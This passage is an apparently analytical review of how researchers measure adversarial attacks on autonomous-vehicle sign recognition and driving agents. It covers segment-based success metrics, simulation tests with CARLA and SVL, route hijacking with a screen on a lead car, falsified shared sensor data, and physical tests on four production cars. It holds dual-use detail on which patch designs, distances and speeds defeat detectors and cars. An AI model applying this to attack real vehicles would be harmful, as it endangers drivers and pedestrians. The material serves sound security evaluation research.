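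Writing SysHA as G^m also shows why one weak segment weakens a hiding attack so much. A 1% success rate in one of six segments lowers the ordinary average by at most about 17 points, but it lowers the geometric mean to 46% even if the attack always works in the other five.

### RP2 worked through

The calculation for RP2 against YOLO v2 uses the rates that Wang and colleagues measured in 2023, and applies their rate for 4 to 5 metres to the whole of the first five metres. The rates for the six segments from 0 to 30 metres are 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%, and their simple average is 56.8%.

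The product of the six rates is 0.0065. At 25 mph, the car travels 11.2 metres per second. If t is one second, the exponent is 5/11.2, or 0.447, and SysHA is 0.0065^0.447, which is 10.5%. The table gives SysHA for other speeds and values of t.

| Time needed to store the sign | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10.5% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| 0.75 s | 5.0% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.5 s | 1.1% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
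| 0.25 s | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The estimate rises with speed because a faster car has fewer chances to store the sign. It falls steeply as t gets shorter. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, so Wang and colleagues report an average SysHA of 6.6% over 60 combinations of these three speeds and twenty values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

The formula gives about 4.9% for the same rates and the same 60 combinations, which does not exactly match that figure. The difference probably comes from an extra rule in the paper. When a stretch overlaps several measured segments, the paper uses the plain average of their rates, which is higher than their geometric mean. The difference should be small for attacks whose rates vary less. For SIB, a 2019 patch attack with more even rates, the formula gives 44.0% and the published figure is 45.1%.

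At some distances, YOLO v2 never finds even a clean sign. These distances inflate RP2's per-frame average but not its SysHA, because a segment with a rate of 100% multiplies the result by 1. The clean sign has an average miss rate of 49.6% over the six segments but a SysHA of zero, because the detector found it in every frame within 10 metres. RP2 therefore adds 7.2 points to the per-frame average, and all of its SysHA is due to the patch.

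### Earlier attacks scored again

Besides RP2 and SIB, Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of FTE, the hiding attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They printed the patterns and filmed them outdoors. In the white-box tests, they ran each attack against the detector it was designed for. The transfer figures are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
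|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

FTE and RP2 fail at different distances. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and in 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. SIB's success rate was at least 56.6% in every segment, which is why it keeps about half of its per-frame rate.

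The SIB study also proposed an appearing attack, so its results can be used to compare the two types. In the white-box tests, the per-frame success rate was 87.1% for the hiding attack and 29.1% for the appearing attack. Taking spatial memory into account reverses the order, with 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. The order also reverses in the transfer tests, where hiding falls from 38.9% to 12.4% and appearing rises from 31.7% to 64.2%. A manufacturer that ranked the two threats by their per-frame rates would prioritize the wrong one, at least if its cars remember signs and accept any false sign that the camera reports for long enough.

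Spatial memory can also make an improvement to an attack worthless. The SIB study introduced a layout meant to make false signs detectable from a wider range of distances. When Wang and colleagues added it to the appearing version of RP2, the average per-frame rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%. The original already worked in every frame at 5 to 10 metres, and one reliable segment is enough. (The formula alone would give 100% in both cases, another sign that the averaging rule affected the published figures.)

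Wang and colleagues still see some use for per-frame rates. They present SysHA and SysAA as substitutes for tests on real cars, meant to measure how much spatial memory alone changes the judgement of an attack. They also point out that the average transfer SysHA of 12.6% is of the same order as the 6.67% they measured on commercial cars. A difference in speed weakens this agreement as evidence. The formula assumed 25 to 35 mph, but the cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them at least five times as many chances to store the sign. At 5 mph, the averaged transfer rates produce a SysHA of practically zero, even with t at one second.

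### Frame shares and a guessed t

Each fᵢ is a share of frames, but SysHA uses it as a different quantity, the probability that the car does not store the sign during a whole stretch. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and the car needs half a second, or ten frames, to store a sign. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, independently, the chance that it finds the sign in all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. A system that requires ten detections in a row therefore fails to store the sign 65% of the time, while one that needs only a single detection in the ten frames practically never fails. SysHA would use 10%, which is too low for the first rule and too high for the second.

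The value of t is also uncertain. The shortest display that Wang and colleagues tried was one second, so t is at most one second for the three cars that remembered signs. The cars were standing still, and a moving car, which sees the sign grow as it approaches, may need more or less time.

Very short values of t are also unlikely, because they would let through too many false signs. With t at 0.05 seconds, a car at 25 mph would have about 54 chances to store a sign over 30 metres. If the detector reported a false sign in 1% of ordinary frames, SysAA for a road with no attacker would be 42%. A product that showed false signs this often would be hard to sell, so its designers must require more consistent detections or have an extremely accurate detector. Yet the published averages give a t of 0.05 seconds the same weight as a t of one second, so the 6.6% for RP2 does not describe any particular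 car. Measuring t would require repeating the same roadside test with displays lasting 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds and so on.

### Results above the lowest segment rate

At 35 mph with t at one second, SysHA for RP2 is 20%, although the patch worked in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. SysHA can exceed 10% even when the attack has to succeed in every segment, because the formula raises this segment's 10% to the power of 0.32 at that speed, which gives 48%.

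This is partly reasonable, because the car crosses the five metres in 0.32 seconds, which is too short to store a sign if t is one second. The attack can therefore fail there as long as it works on both sides. But the result then depends on the neighbouring segments, and the formula doesn't account for where in them the misses fell. Segments about as long as vt avoid the problem. At 25 mph, the five-metre segments would fit a t of 0.45 seconds, and SysHA for RP2 would be the product of the six rates, 0.65%.

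The formula estimates how often the car passes the sign without having displayed it, so a detection at 8 metres counts as much as one at 28. A car that has to brake for the sign must detect it earlier. At 30 mph, the braking distance is about 15 metres, so only detections in the three farthest segments can help, and RP2 had its lowest rates in the nearer ones. Restricting the calculation to 15 to 30 metres, with t at one second, raises RP2's SysHA from 15% to 85%. The clean sign scores 87% in the same calculation, so for this detector and speed the restricted figure mainly measures how weak the detector is.

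### Correlation between segments

The product in SysHA is correct only if success in one stretch does not affect the chance of success in the next. On a real road, the print, sunlight, camera and detector are the same throughout an approach, so glare that spoils the attack at 25 metres may well spoil it at 15. This positive correlation concentrates successes in some approaches and failures in others. The table shows the result for two stretches, each with a 50% chance of a successful attack.

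| Relation between the two stretches | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works in both or in neither | 50% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 75% |
| The attack works in exactly one of them | 0% | 100% |

Positive correlation therefore makes hiding attacks more successful than SysHA predicts and appearing attacks less successful than SysAA predicts. Under perfect correlation, a hiding attack succeeds as often as it does in its worst stretch, and an appearing attack as often as it does in its best. For RP2 at 25 mph with t at 0.45 seconds, the rate would be 10% instead of 0.65%. The gap between hiding and appearing attacks is probably smaller than in the published figures, and perfect correlation would eliminate it if the rates were equal in every stretch.

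The transfer results also show this effect, although the correlation there comes from differences between detectors. Averaging RP2's segment rates over the six detectors and then calculating SysHA gives about 4%. Wang and colleagues calculated SysHA for each detector first and then averaged, which gave 14.5%. The averaging rule for overlapping stretches may account for part of the gap, but RP2's averaged rates are fairly even, so most of the gap probably arises because the patch fools some detectors at nearly every distance and others at hardly any. Averaging over detectors first hides this pattern, just as averaging over approaches hides the difference between dull and bright afternoons.

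Researchers who have filmed complete approaches can avoid the independence assumption by keeping each approach's frames in order, applying the product's storage rule or several plausible rules, and counting the approaches in which the car would never have stored the sign. This requires recordings of many separate approaches.

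## Measuring driving outcomes in simulation

Researchers have to let a car drive to learn how an attack affects its driving, and most do so in a simulator. Measuring detection alone is not enough, because a car may detect a STOP sign but brake too late, or miss the sign and stop anyway because of the traffic ahead.

### How a closed-loop test runs

Researchers choose a scenario, which fixes the map, route, weather and other traffic. They also choose a driving agent, the complete software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, in steps of 0.05 seconds. In each step, CARLA produced the camera images and other sensor readings, waited for the agent's commands, and then moved the car and the traffic.

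In an open-loop test, by contrast, the agent processes a recorded drive, and its commands don't affect the images that follow. A steering error that would take a real car off the road therefore appears only as one wrong output. Some studies use both kinds of test, including *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers can introduce an attack at several points in the test. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed a pattern on a virtual road, so the simulator drew it and the agent's camera filmed it. Sahu and colleagues altered the camera images before the agent received them. Wang and colleagues (2023) deleted entries from the list of detected objects without changing the images. The later researchers introduce the attack, the more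 steps they skip, and they need measurements from elsewhere to replace those steps.

Researchers then run the scenario with and without the attack and record what the car does. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents, provides ready-made measures, including collisions, red lights and stop signs the car runs, lane departures, and the share of the route it completes.

### Five attacks and no STOP sign violations

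Wang and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks would make a car run a STOP sign, using five pairs of attack and detector: RP2 against YOLO v2, SIB against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE against YOLO v3 and YOLO v5. None of the attacks' authors could supply source code, so the team rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that the SIB researchers had shared. In the original outdoor set-up, the rebuilt RP2 had a per-frame success rate of 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%.

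A simulator may draw a printed pattern differently from how a camera would film it. The team avoided this problem by using the miss rates from their films of real signs, described above. In the SVL simulator, they passed the STOP sign's true position to the tracker as a detection and randomly deleted detections with the measured probability. If a patch had hidden the sign in 60% of the filmed frames at some distance, the simulated car lost about 60% of its detections at that distance. The planner came from Baidu Apollo and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

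The five pairs had per-frame rates between 5.2% and 71.2%. The paper reports no violations for any of them at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Each test cell had ten runs from varying starting positions. The tracker always had a record of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. For example, this distance is about 15 metres at 30 mph, and YOLO v3 detected the sign carrying the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

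The unattacked baseline weakens part of this result. The main table shows no violations for the clean sign at any speed, but a later table omits RP2 at 30 and 35 mph and FTE against YOLO v3 at 35 mph because the car did not always stop for the clean sign in those cases. The filmed detection rates support the later table, since YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, about the distance a car needs to stop from 35 mph. For the three pairs in both tables, the car always stopped for the clean sign in six test cells, and the 60 attacked runs in those cells produced no violations. Each cell had only ten runs, however, and a car that ran the sign on one approach in five would still complete all ten without a violation about one time in nine.

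The finding doesn't extend to every hiding attack. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to test an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The unmodified pattern led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. Across the detectors, the rate ranged from 0% to 20% at 25 mph and from 60% to 100% at 35 mph. The paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the detectors' own failures may have caused some of these collisions.

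### Braking distance and the system-critical range

The minimum braking distance follows from the car's speed v and its deceleration a:

d = v² / (2a)

The formula ignores the time the system needs to react. With hard braking at 6 m/s², it gives a braking distance of about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. An attacker gains nothing by hiding the sign from a car that is closer than its braking distance.

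An attack also makes no difference at distances where the detector cannot find even a clean sign. Wang and colleagues define the system-critical range as the distances from the minimum braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector still finds a clean sign in a small share of frames. They set the far limit at such a low detection rate because some trackers keep a record long after the last detection. To succeed against such a tracker, the attack has to stop it from opening a record at all.

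The published averages for this range, such as 33.1% for RP2, match distances starting at 5 metres, but a car at 25 mph needs 10 metres to stop. Starting at 10 metres raises RP2's rate to 44.6%, which is still below the clean sign's miss rate of 48.7%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE to work in the system-critical range, printed the new patterns, and repeated the filming and the simulation. The table shows the violation rates for the redesigned attacks. The original versions had a rate of 0% in each of these cells. A dash marks a speed at which the car did not always stop for the clean sign.

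| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The redesigned attacks caused violations in 43 of 60 runs, or 72%. The 10% in the last row is for a pattern that was modified further, because the standard redesign caused no violations at 25 mph.

Averaged over the three pairs, the per-frame rate rose from 55% to 74% over all distances and from 31% to 69% within the system-critical range. The second increase is much closer to the change in driving outcomes. The attacks were white-box, so the 72% applies to an attacker who knows the detector.

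### How speed, braking and tracking change the rate

The violation rate for the FTE pattern for YOLO v5 rose from 10% at 25 mph to 100% at 35 mph. At 35 mph, the car has to detect the sign at 20 metres or more, and the standard redesign hid it in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car can use detections down to about 10 metres, and that pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. Testing at only one speed could therefore have given a misleading picture of how often this attack succeeds.

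Wang and colleagues also tested FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with different car settings. The table shows the violation rates for the original and redesigned patterns at two decelerations. H and R are the tracker's thresholds for opening and deleting a record.

| Tracker (H, R) | Original, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned, 3.4 m/s² | Original, 6 m/s² | Redesigned, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
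| 3, 5 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 4, 40 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With gentle braking, even the original attack sometimes succeeded, because the car had to detect the sign from farther away. The claim that existing attacks cause no violations therefore depends on the car braking hard. Tracking made less difference than braking. The original attack caused four violations with R = 40 and two with R = 6, even though the longer memory of R = 40 should help the car. This difference of two runs in ten may be chance.

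These settings have no published baseline for the clean sign, which matters at the lower deceleration. The formula gives a stopping distance of 36 metres for a car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph. YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so the car might have failed to stop at some clean signs too. The original FTE pattern hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres. If the car had needed the full 36 metres, it would have failed to stop every time, so it could probably brake harder than the setting suggests.

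### Steering attacks that the agent overruled

Wong and colleagues tested three complete agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, that other teams had submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard. They chose agents that rely on camera images and use no LiDAR, and did not change the agents' code. The tests took place on one straight road and one right turn in a single virtual town, where all three agents drove without errors when not under attack. They designed the patterns with white-box access to each agent's neural network, but assumed the attacker knew nothing about the rest of the agent's software.

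The stopping test for TCP compared four conditions on the straight road: no pattern, random noise, a pattern designed without accounting for the simulator's lighting, and a pattern designed to account for it. Only the last made the car stop and fail to complete its route, and three repetitions gave the same result. Because the random noise, which served as a control, did not stop the car, the stop was due to the pattern's design. Stopping attacks also worked against NEAT and Rails.

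The steering attacks were meant to push the car into the opposite lane or make it miss the turn. Wong and colleagues report results for two agents, TCP and NEAT, and every attack failed at first. Each agent's network predicts waypoints, the next few positions the car should reach. The agent calculates an aim angle from them, and a PID controller, a standard feedback mechanism, converts the angle into a steering command. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, a rule makes the agent discard them and steer towards the target.

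The patterns did change the aim angle, but the steering commands hardly changed. To find out which part of the software was responsible, the team interfered with the agents directly:

- They replaced the aim angle with a constant left turn, as if an attacker had complete control of the network. The car still stayed in its lane.
- They switched off TCP's rules. The pattern now made the car leave its lane.
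- They switched off NEAT's rules. The pattern still failed, but a constant false aim angle now moved the car out of its lane. The pattern's effect was probably too weak to get through the PID controller.

These steering attacks would have counted as successes in a test of the network alone. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on a commercial car, because they cannot switch off one rule in its software and drive the same approach again. Wong and colleagues also calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations. The rule corrects the car's direction but not its speed, which may explain why the stopping attacks succeeded.

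### Measuring a diverted route

An attacker might want the car to keep driving, but to the wrong place. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tested an attack called JackZebra, in which a car with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim and changes the displayed pattern according to how the victim responds. From each of 13 ordinary routes in CARLA they derived three false routes, with one, two and three intersections, making 39 in all. They used two outcome measures:

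- The hijacking success rate is the share of trials in which the victim comes within a set distance of the attacker's destination, for example 6 metres, before a time limit.
- The hijacking compliance rate is the greatest distance the victim travels along the false route, divided by the length of that route.

The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes (87%) against each of two agents, TCP and SimLingo, the latter built on a vision-language model. Average compliance was 92.9% for TCP and 91.4% for SimLingo. Across both agents, 25 of 26 trials succeeded on routes with one intersection and 20 of 26 on routes with three. The 39 routes share 13 starting points, so they provide less independent evidence than 39 routes with separate starting points would.

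Some of the failures were simulator software crashes, and the paper does not report how many. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the success rate for a reason unrelated to the victim's robustness. If two of the five failures against an agent were software crashes, the success rate among valid trials would be 34 of 37, or 92%.

Success rate and compliance can lead to different conclusions about a defence. Sun and colleagues added a filter to TCP that smooths suspicious image regions. On routes with one intersection, the attack's success fell from 13 of 14 trials to 9 of 14, but compliance fell only from 96.7% to 92.1%. In four of the five trials where the attack failed despite this high compliance, the victim had completed 98 to 99% of the false route before drifting away. (The main results list 13 such routes, all successful against TCP, so the two sets of trials do not match exactly.)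 Compliance is also above zero when the victim ignores the attack, because the victim still covers the part of the false route before the first intersection.

These results are hard to reconcile with the failed steering attacks on TCP. One possible explanation is that a moving screen, unlike a fixed pattern, stays in view and can correct its effect. The two teams also used different versions of CARLA, and Sun and colleagues do not say whether their version of TCP applies the GPS rule. The victim may also partly follow the car ahead, whatever its screen displays. Sun and colleagues' simulated trials had no control with the same lead car and a blank or random screen, so the 87% measures the combined effect of the car and the pattern.

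### Scoring a whole drive

Sahu and colleagues used the Leaderboard's driving score to measure attacks. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18.

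The two agents tested, Transfuser and InterFuser, drove a single 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. The attacks blurred the camera images, added ghost objects to them or distorted them with simulated electromagnetic interference. They ran at every time step, every fourth step or every eleventh. The agents' other sensors worked normally. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent and attack | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
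|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, no attack | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Transfuser, blur in every step | 64.8% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Transfuser, severe interference in every step | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| InterFuser, no attack | 74.2% | 1.0 | 74.2 |
| InterFuser, blur in every step | 9.2% | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| InterFuser, severe interference in every eleventh step | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |

With blurred input, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Under severe interference, it got stuck after about 3 metres, with no infraction that lowered its score. The score fell by more than 99% in both drives, but a passenger would much prefer the second. The score is useful for ranking agents in a competition, but when it is used to measure attacks, the separate infraction counts need to be reported with it.

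InterFuser's baseline is also a problem, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. It scored higher in 3 of the 18 attacked settings, and in all three it finished the route without an infraction. Sahu and colleagues mention that a small change in one command alters the behaviour of the surrounding traffic and that the simulator has some randomness, which are more plausible explanations than interference improving driving. Their tables give one score per setting and no spread between repeated runs, so a reader cannot tell which differences exceed this variation. With ghost objects at the lower strength, for example, Transfuser scored 23.4 when the attack affected every step and 1.1 when it affected every fourth. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to this variation, but ranking the weaker settings would require many more drives.

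### False data from another car

Some proposed systems let cars exchange sensor data so that each can see around obstacles. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied an attacker who joins such an exchange and falsifies the data from one car. The falsified data make a real vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. These small shifts can cause the victim's tracking and prediction software to detect a lane change that is not happening or miss one that is.

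For single frames, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the detected box and the box the attacker wanted overlapped by more than half of their combined area. On simulated data, the attack succeeded 75 to 94% of the time, depending on the fusion model. They then applied the attack to recorded drives and checked whether the victim predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres. An attacker with full knowledge of the prediction model achieved this in 25 to 46% of the simulated scenarios.

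The team also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, because neither number shows whether the car would brake. In the 12 cases where the attack made a vehicle seem to move into the victim's lane, the victim braked without reason in 9 (75%). In the 10 cases where the attack hid a vehicle that really was approaching, the risk of a collision rose in 4 (40%). Increased risk is a weaker criterion than a crash because it includes less serious outcomes as well as actual collisions. The braking rate is higher than the rate of predicted close approaches in the recordings, but the scenarios and criteria differ, so the increase is not evidence of an effect of closing the loop.

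### Do simulated rates match physical ones?

SVL and CARLA allow researchers to repeat a drive under nearly the same conditions, but the results can still differ from what would happen on a real road, partly because of how a simulator renders light. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached their patterns. They tried to model the effect, then switched off the lighting on the patterns instead, so their stopping attacks worked on a surface that sunlight did not affect. Sun and colleagues tested one false route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and the vehicle fully followed it in 11. Two of the three failures occurred in heavy rain, and the third at a cloudy sunset, when a reflection changed the pattern's colours.

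Wang and colleagues filmed real signs to avoid errors in how a simulator draws them, but their simulation introduced a different error. It treats each frame as independent when determining whether the car loses the sign, although misses on a real road are probably correlated. At 25 mph, a car crosses five metres in nine frames if its camera takes 20 images per second. With a miss rate of 50%, the chance of losing the sign in all nine is only 0.2% if the frames are independent, but close to 50% if they are strongly correlated. The simulation may therefore underestimate how often attacks with middling miss rates succeed. Correlation makes little difference when miss rates are near 0% or 100%, so it is unlikely to change the findings that SIB fails at 30 mph and the redesigned FTE succeeds at 35 mph.

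The agents may also drive unlike any commercial product. Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses any of the three agents they attacked. In tests by Sun and colleagues, SimLingo averaged 97 hard brakes per route without an attack and 44 while it was being hijacked. Even if the count includes several time steps of the same braking, that is too much hard braking for a commercial car.

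These studies provide little direct evidence on whether simulator results agree with physical tests. Wang and colleagues state that results in SVL can correlate highly with physical tests, and cite two earlier attack studies, one on lane centring and one on planning software that an attacker can cause to stop the car needlessly. A high correlation would mean that attacks that are stronger in the simulator tend to be stronger on the road, but the two success rates could still be far apart. Wang and colleagues also write that the effect of their own attacks on real driving systems remains unclear.

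Zhang and colleagues used both simulated and real recordings, which allows a partial comparison. For the same fusion model, the single-frame success rate was 75% on simulated data and 76% on real data. The share of scenarios with a predicted approach to within 3 metres was 24.5% in simulation and 11.1% in the real recordings. Much of this gap may come from the choice of scenarios. Without an attack, the average closest predicted distance was about 4.6 metres in the simulated drives and 7.1 metres in the real ones, so the attack had to reduce the distance by more in the real recordings to reach 3 metres.

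Sun and colleagues also tried their attack indoors on a small model car, with a phone as the screen. TCP steered the car from a separate computer. Without a pattern, the average steering angle was close to zero. In one of the two rooms, the left-turn pattern produced an average angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the right-turn pattern produced 13.1 degrees to the right. Compliance was 100% in both rooms, which confirms that a filmed screen can steer this network. The model car had no intersections to cross and no route to return to, so this test cannot confirm the simulator result of 34 of 39.

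## Measuring on production cars and real sensors

Outside testers of a production car can observe little more than its dashboard symbols and its movement, whereas a simulator logs every detection, tracker record and steering command. The testers have to judge an attack by the last step of a process they cannot see, so a badly chosen site or a glance at the display at the wrong moment can change the result.

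### Testing a closed product

Wang and colleagues ran their 2024 tests of commercial traffic sign recognition on the roof of a parking structure, where they could keep other cars and people away and keep the adversarial patterns out of sight of public roads. They placed the signs as US traffic rules require. The car started about 50 metres from the sign, farther than it could recognise an ordinary one, so each run included its first chance to recognise the sign.

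The roof had a speed limit of 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. Light affects how a camera records a printed pattern, so the team tested only on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm and checked with a light meter that the level stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.

Every car also drove past clean signs, three times for each type of sign it recognises, and displayed the sign correctly in all 15 runs. Without these runs, a blank display could simply mean that the car does not recognise that type of sign. Two of the four models ignore STOP signs, so any patch tested on a STOP sign would have had a 100% success rate against them.

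The tester also has to check the display at the right moment. The three car models that recognise speed limits show a new limit only when the car's body is halfway past the sign, so a tester who checked ten metres before the sign would record a miss in every run, even without an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore defined success by what the display shows when the driver has to react. A hiding attack succeeds if the display shows no speed limit when the car passes the sign, or no STOP sign before the car passes it.

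The STOP rule is strict because, read literally, it counts an attack as failed if the sign appears on the display at any point of the approach, even for a moment at 40 metres. A car with spatial memory keeps the symbol on the display once it has detected the sign. A car without it might show the symbol only briefly, and the driver could easily miss it, but the attack would still count as failed.

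### Thirty test cells on four car models

The team borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, which they call C1 to C4. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, do not reveal which four they tested.

All the attacks were hiding attacks on a STOP sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The team chose RP2, SIB and FTE because they were the only published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. They designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. C1 recognises only STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed-limit signs, and C2 recognises both. Testing six patterns on each of these five pairings of car and sign gave 30 test cells. The table shows how many of the three runs in each cell succeeded.

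| Attack, surrogate | C1, STOP | C2, STOP | C2, speed limit | C3, speed limit | C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two cells succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, which gives the overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, or 51.6% on average. Those rates did not predict which attack would work on a real car. FTE had the highest published rate but failed in all 30 runs, while one of the two versions of RP2, which had the lowest published rate, defeated C2 every time.

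Success depended on both the attack and the surrogate model used to design it. RP2 worked against C2 only when designed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when designed on YOLO v5. A team using just one of these surrogates would have found that one attack worked and reported the other as harmless.

Two of the 14 signs were clean and twelve carried attacks, so the test had no control pattern, such as a random texture covering a STOP sign. The four patterns that failed against C2's STOP-sign recognition partly make up for this. If they covered about as much of the sign as the two that succeeded, then the successful patterns must have worked because of their design, not just because they covered the sign.

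The 6.67% figure weights every cell equally, so it depends on which cars and signs the team could include. For STOP signs alone the rate is 2 of 12 cells, or 16.7%, and for speed limits it is 0 of 18. The overall rate also applies only to an attacker who picks one of the six patterns at random. An attacker who can rent the same model and try all six needs only one that works. Such an attacker would have found a working pattern for one of the five pairings of car and sign (20%). That pattern worked in all three runs, but three runs are too few to tell whether it always works or only usually does.

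Appearing attacks are missing from the test. They would probably have done better on the three models with spatial memory.

### Earlier tests on single cars

Earlier studies tested one car at a time. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Nir Morgulis and three colleagues at the car-electronics supplier Harman drove an unnamed car past clean and altered speed-limit signs on a test track in the Negev desert. They made several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying the car's position in the lane, over several hours as the daylight changed. They recorded the sign recogniser's output from the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units, instead of watching the dashboard.

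The team observed four reactions and sorted them as follows:

- The car read the original speed limit (failure).
- The car read the limit the attacker had chosen (success).
- The car did not react to the sign (failure).
- The recogniser froze for about a minute (success).

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap. When the car didn't react to a sign, the Harman team counted the attack as a failure because they considered ignoring a manipulated sign a valid response. Wang and colleagues counted the same event as a success because their attacks were meant to hide the sign from the car. Counting it their way could only have raised the Harman team's rate.

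The 40% is a share of signs that the team had carefully selected. They first showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen to a camera and had a second neural network read the images. About 100 designs fooled this network from more than 90% of the viewing positions at which it read the clean sign correctly. The team then chose by hand which of these to print, so fewer than 40 designs, or under 3% of the original 1,500, can have fooled the car. The team did not test the rejected designs on the car, so their success rate is unknown, but the team's first guess for an unscreened design was below 5%.

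Wang and colleagues point out that under misclassifying attacks like these, a car with spatial memory may read a speed-limit sign as 50 from far away and as 80 from close up. The attack then has to work in the last stretch before the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, or in the farthest stretch if the first reading stays. As far as these studies report, nobody has published which rule production cars follow, but a tester could find out by showing a car two ordinary signs, one after the other.

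Jia and colleagues tested a 2021-model car that recognises only speed limits. They drove it past two altered 40 km/h signs, one meant to go undetected and the other meant to be misread as any other sign. Both attacks counted as successful because the display did not show 40 after the car had passed. A blank display and a wrong number both meet this criterion, so the result does not establish that the second attack made the car misread the sign.

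Wang and colleagues found two earlier tests on cars, and the researchers behind both confirmed to them that each attack was run only once. One was the test by Jia and colleagues, and the other was a 2024 study that presented images from text-to-image generators to a Tesla to see whether it would report signs that were not there.

| Test | Cars | What counted as success | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
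| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | 1 | the chosen wrong limit, or a frozen recogniser | pre-selected signs, several laps | about 40% of signs |
| Jia and colleagues | 1 | correct limit not displayed after passing | 2 attacks, 1 run each | both succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | sign not displayed when the driver needs it | 30 cells, 3 runs each | 2 cells, in every run |

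Other work on production cars looked for weaknesses without calculating a success rate. The Harman paper summarises a study of a Tesla by Tencent's Keen Security Lab. The lab's researchers started the automatic wipers by showing images on a screen in front of the car, and made the lane detection miss a heavily blurred lane marking. They also used stickers on the road to create a false lane, but had not yet done this in real driving.

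The three tests in the table measured what the car reported, not whether it braked or changed speed, so their rates apply to the information a driver receives. A car that acts on its own sign readings might respond differently, for instance because it also uses a map.

### Why so few attacks worked

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% has several possible causes, and Wang and colleagues write that they only partly understand their results because the commercial systems are closed.

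Part of the drop arises because the published transfer rates are based on frames, while the tests on cars counted whole encounters. In the earlier calculation for six academic detectors, spatial memory reduced the average rate from 39.1% to 12.6%, so a large drop appears even without commercial software.

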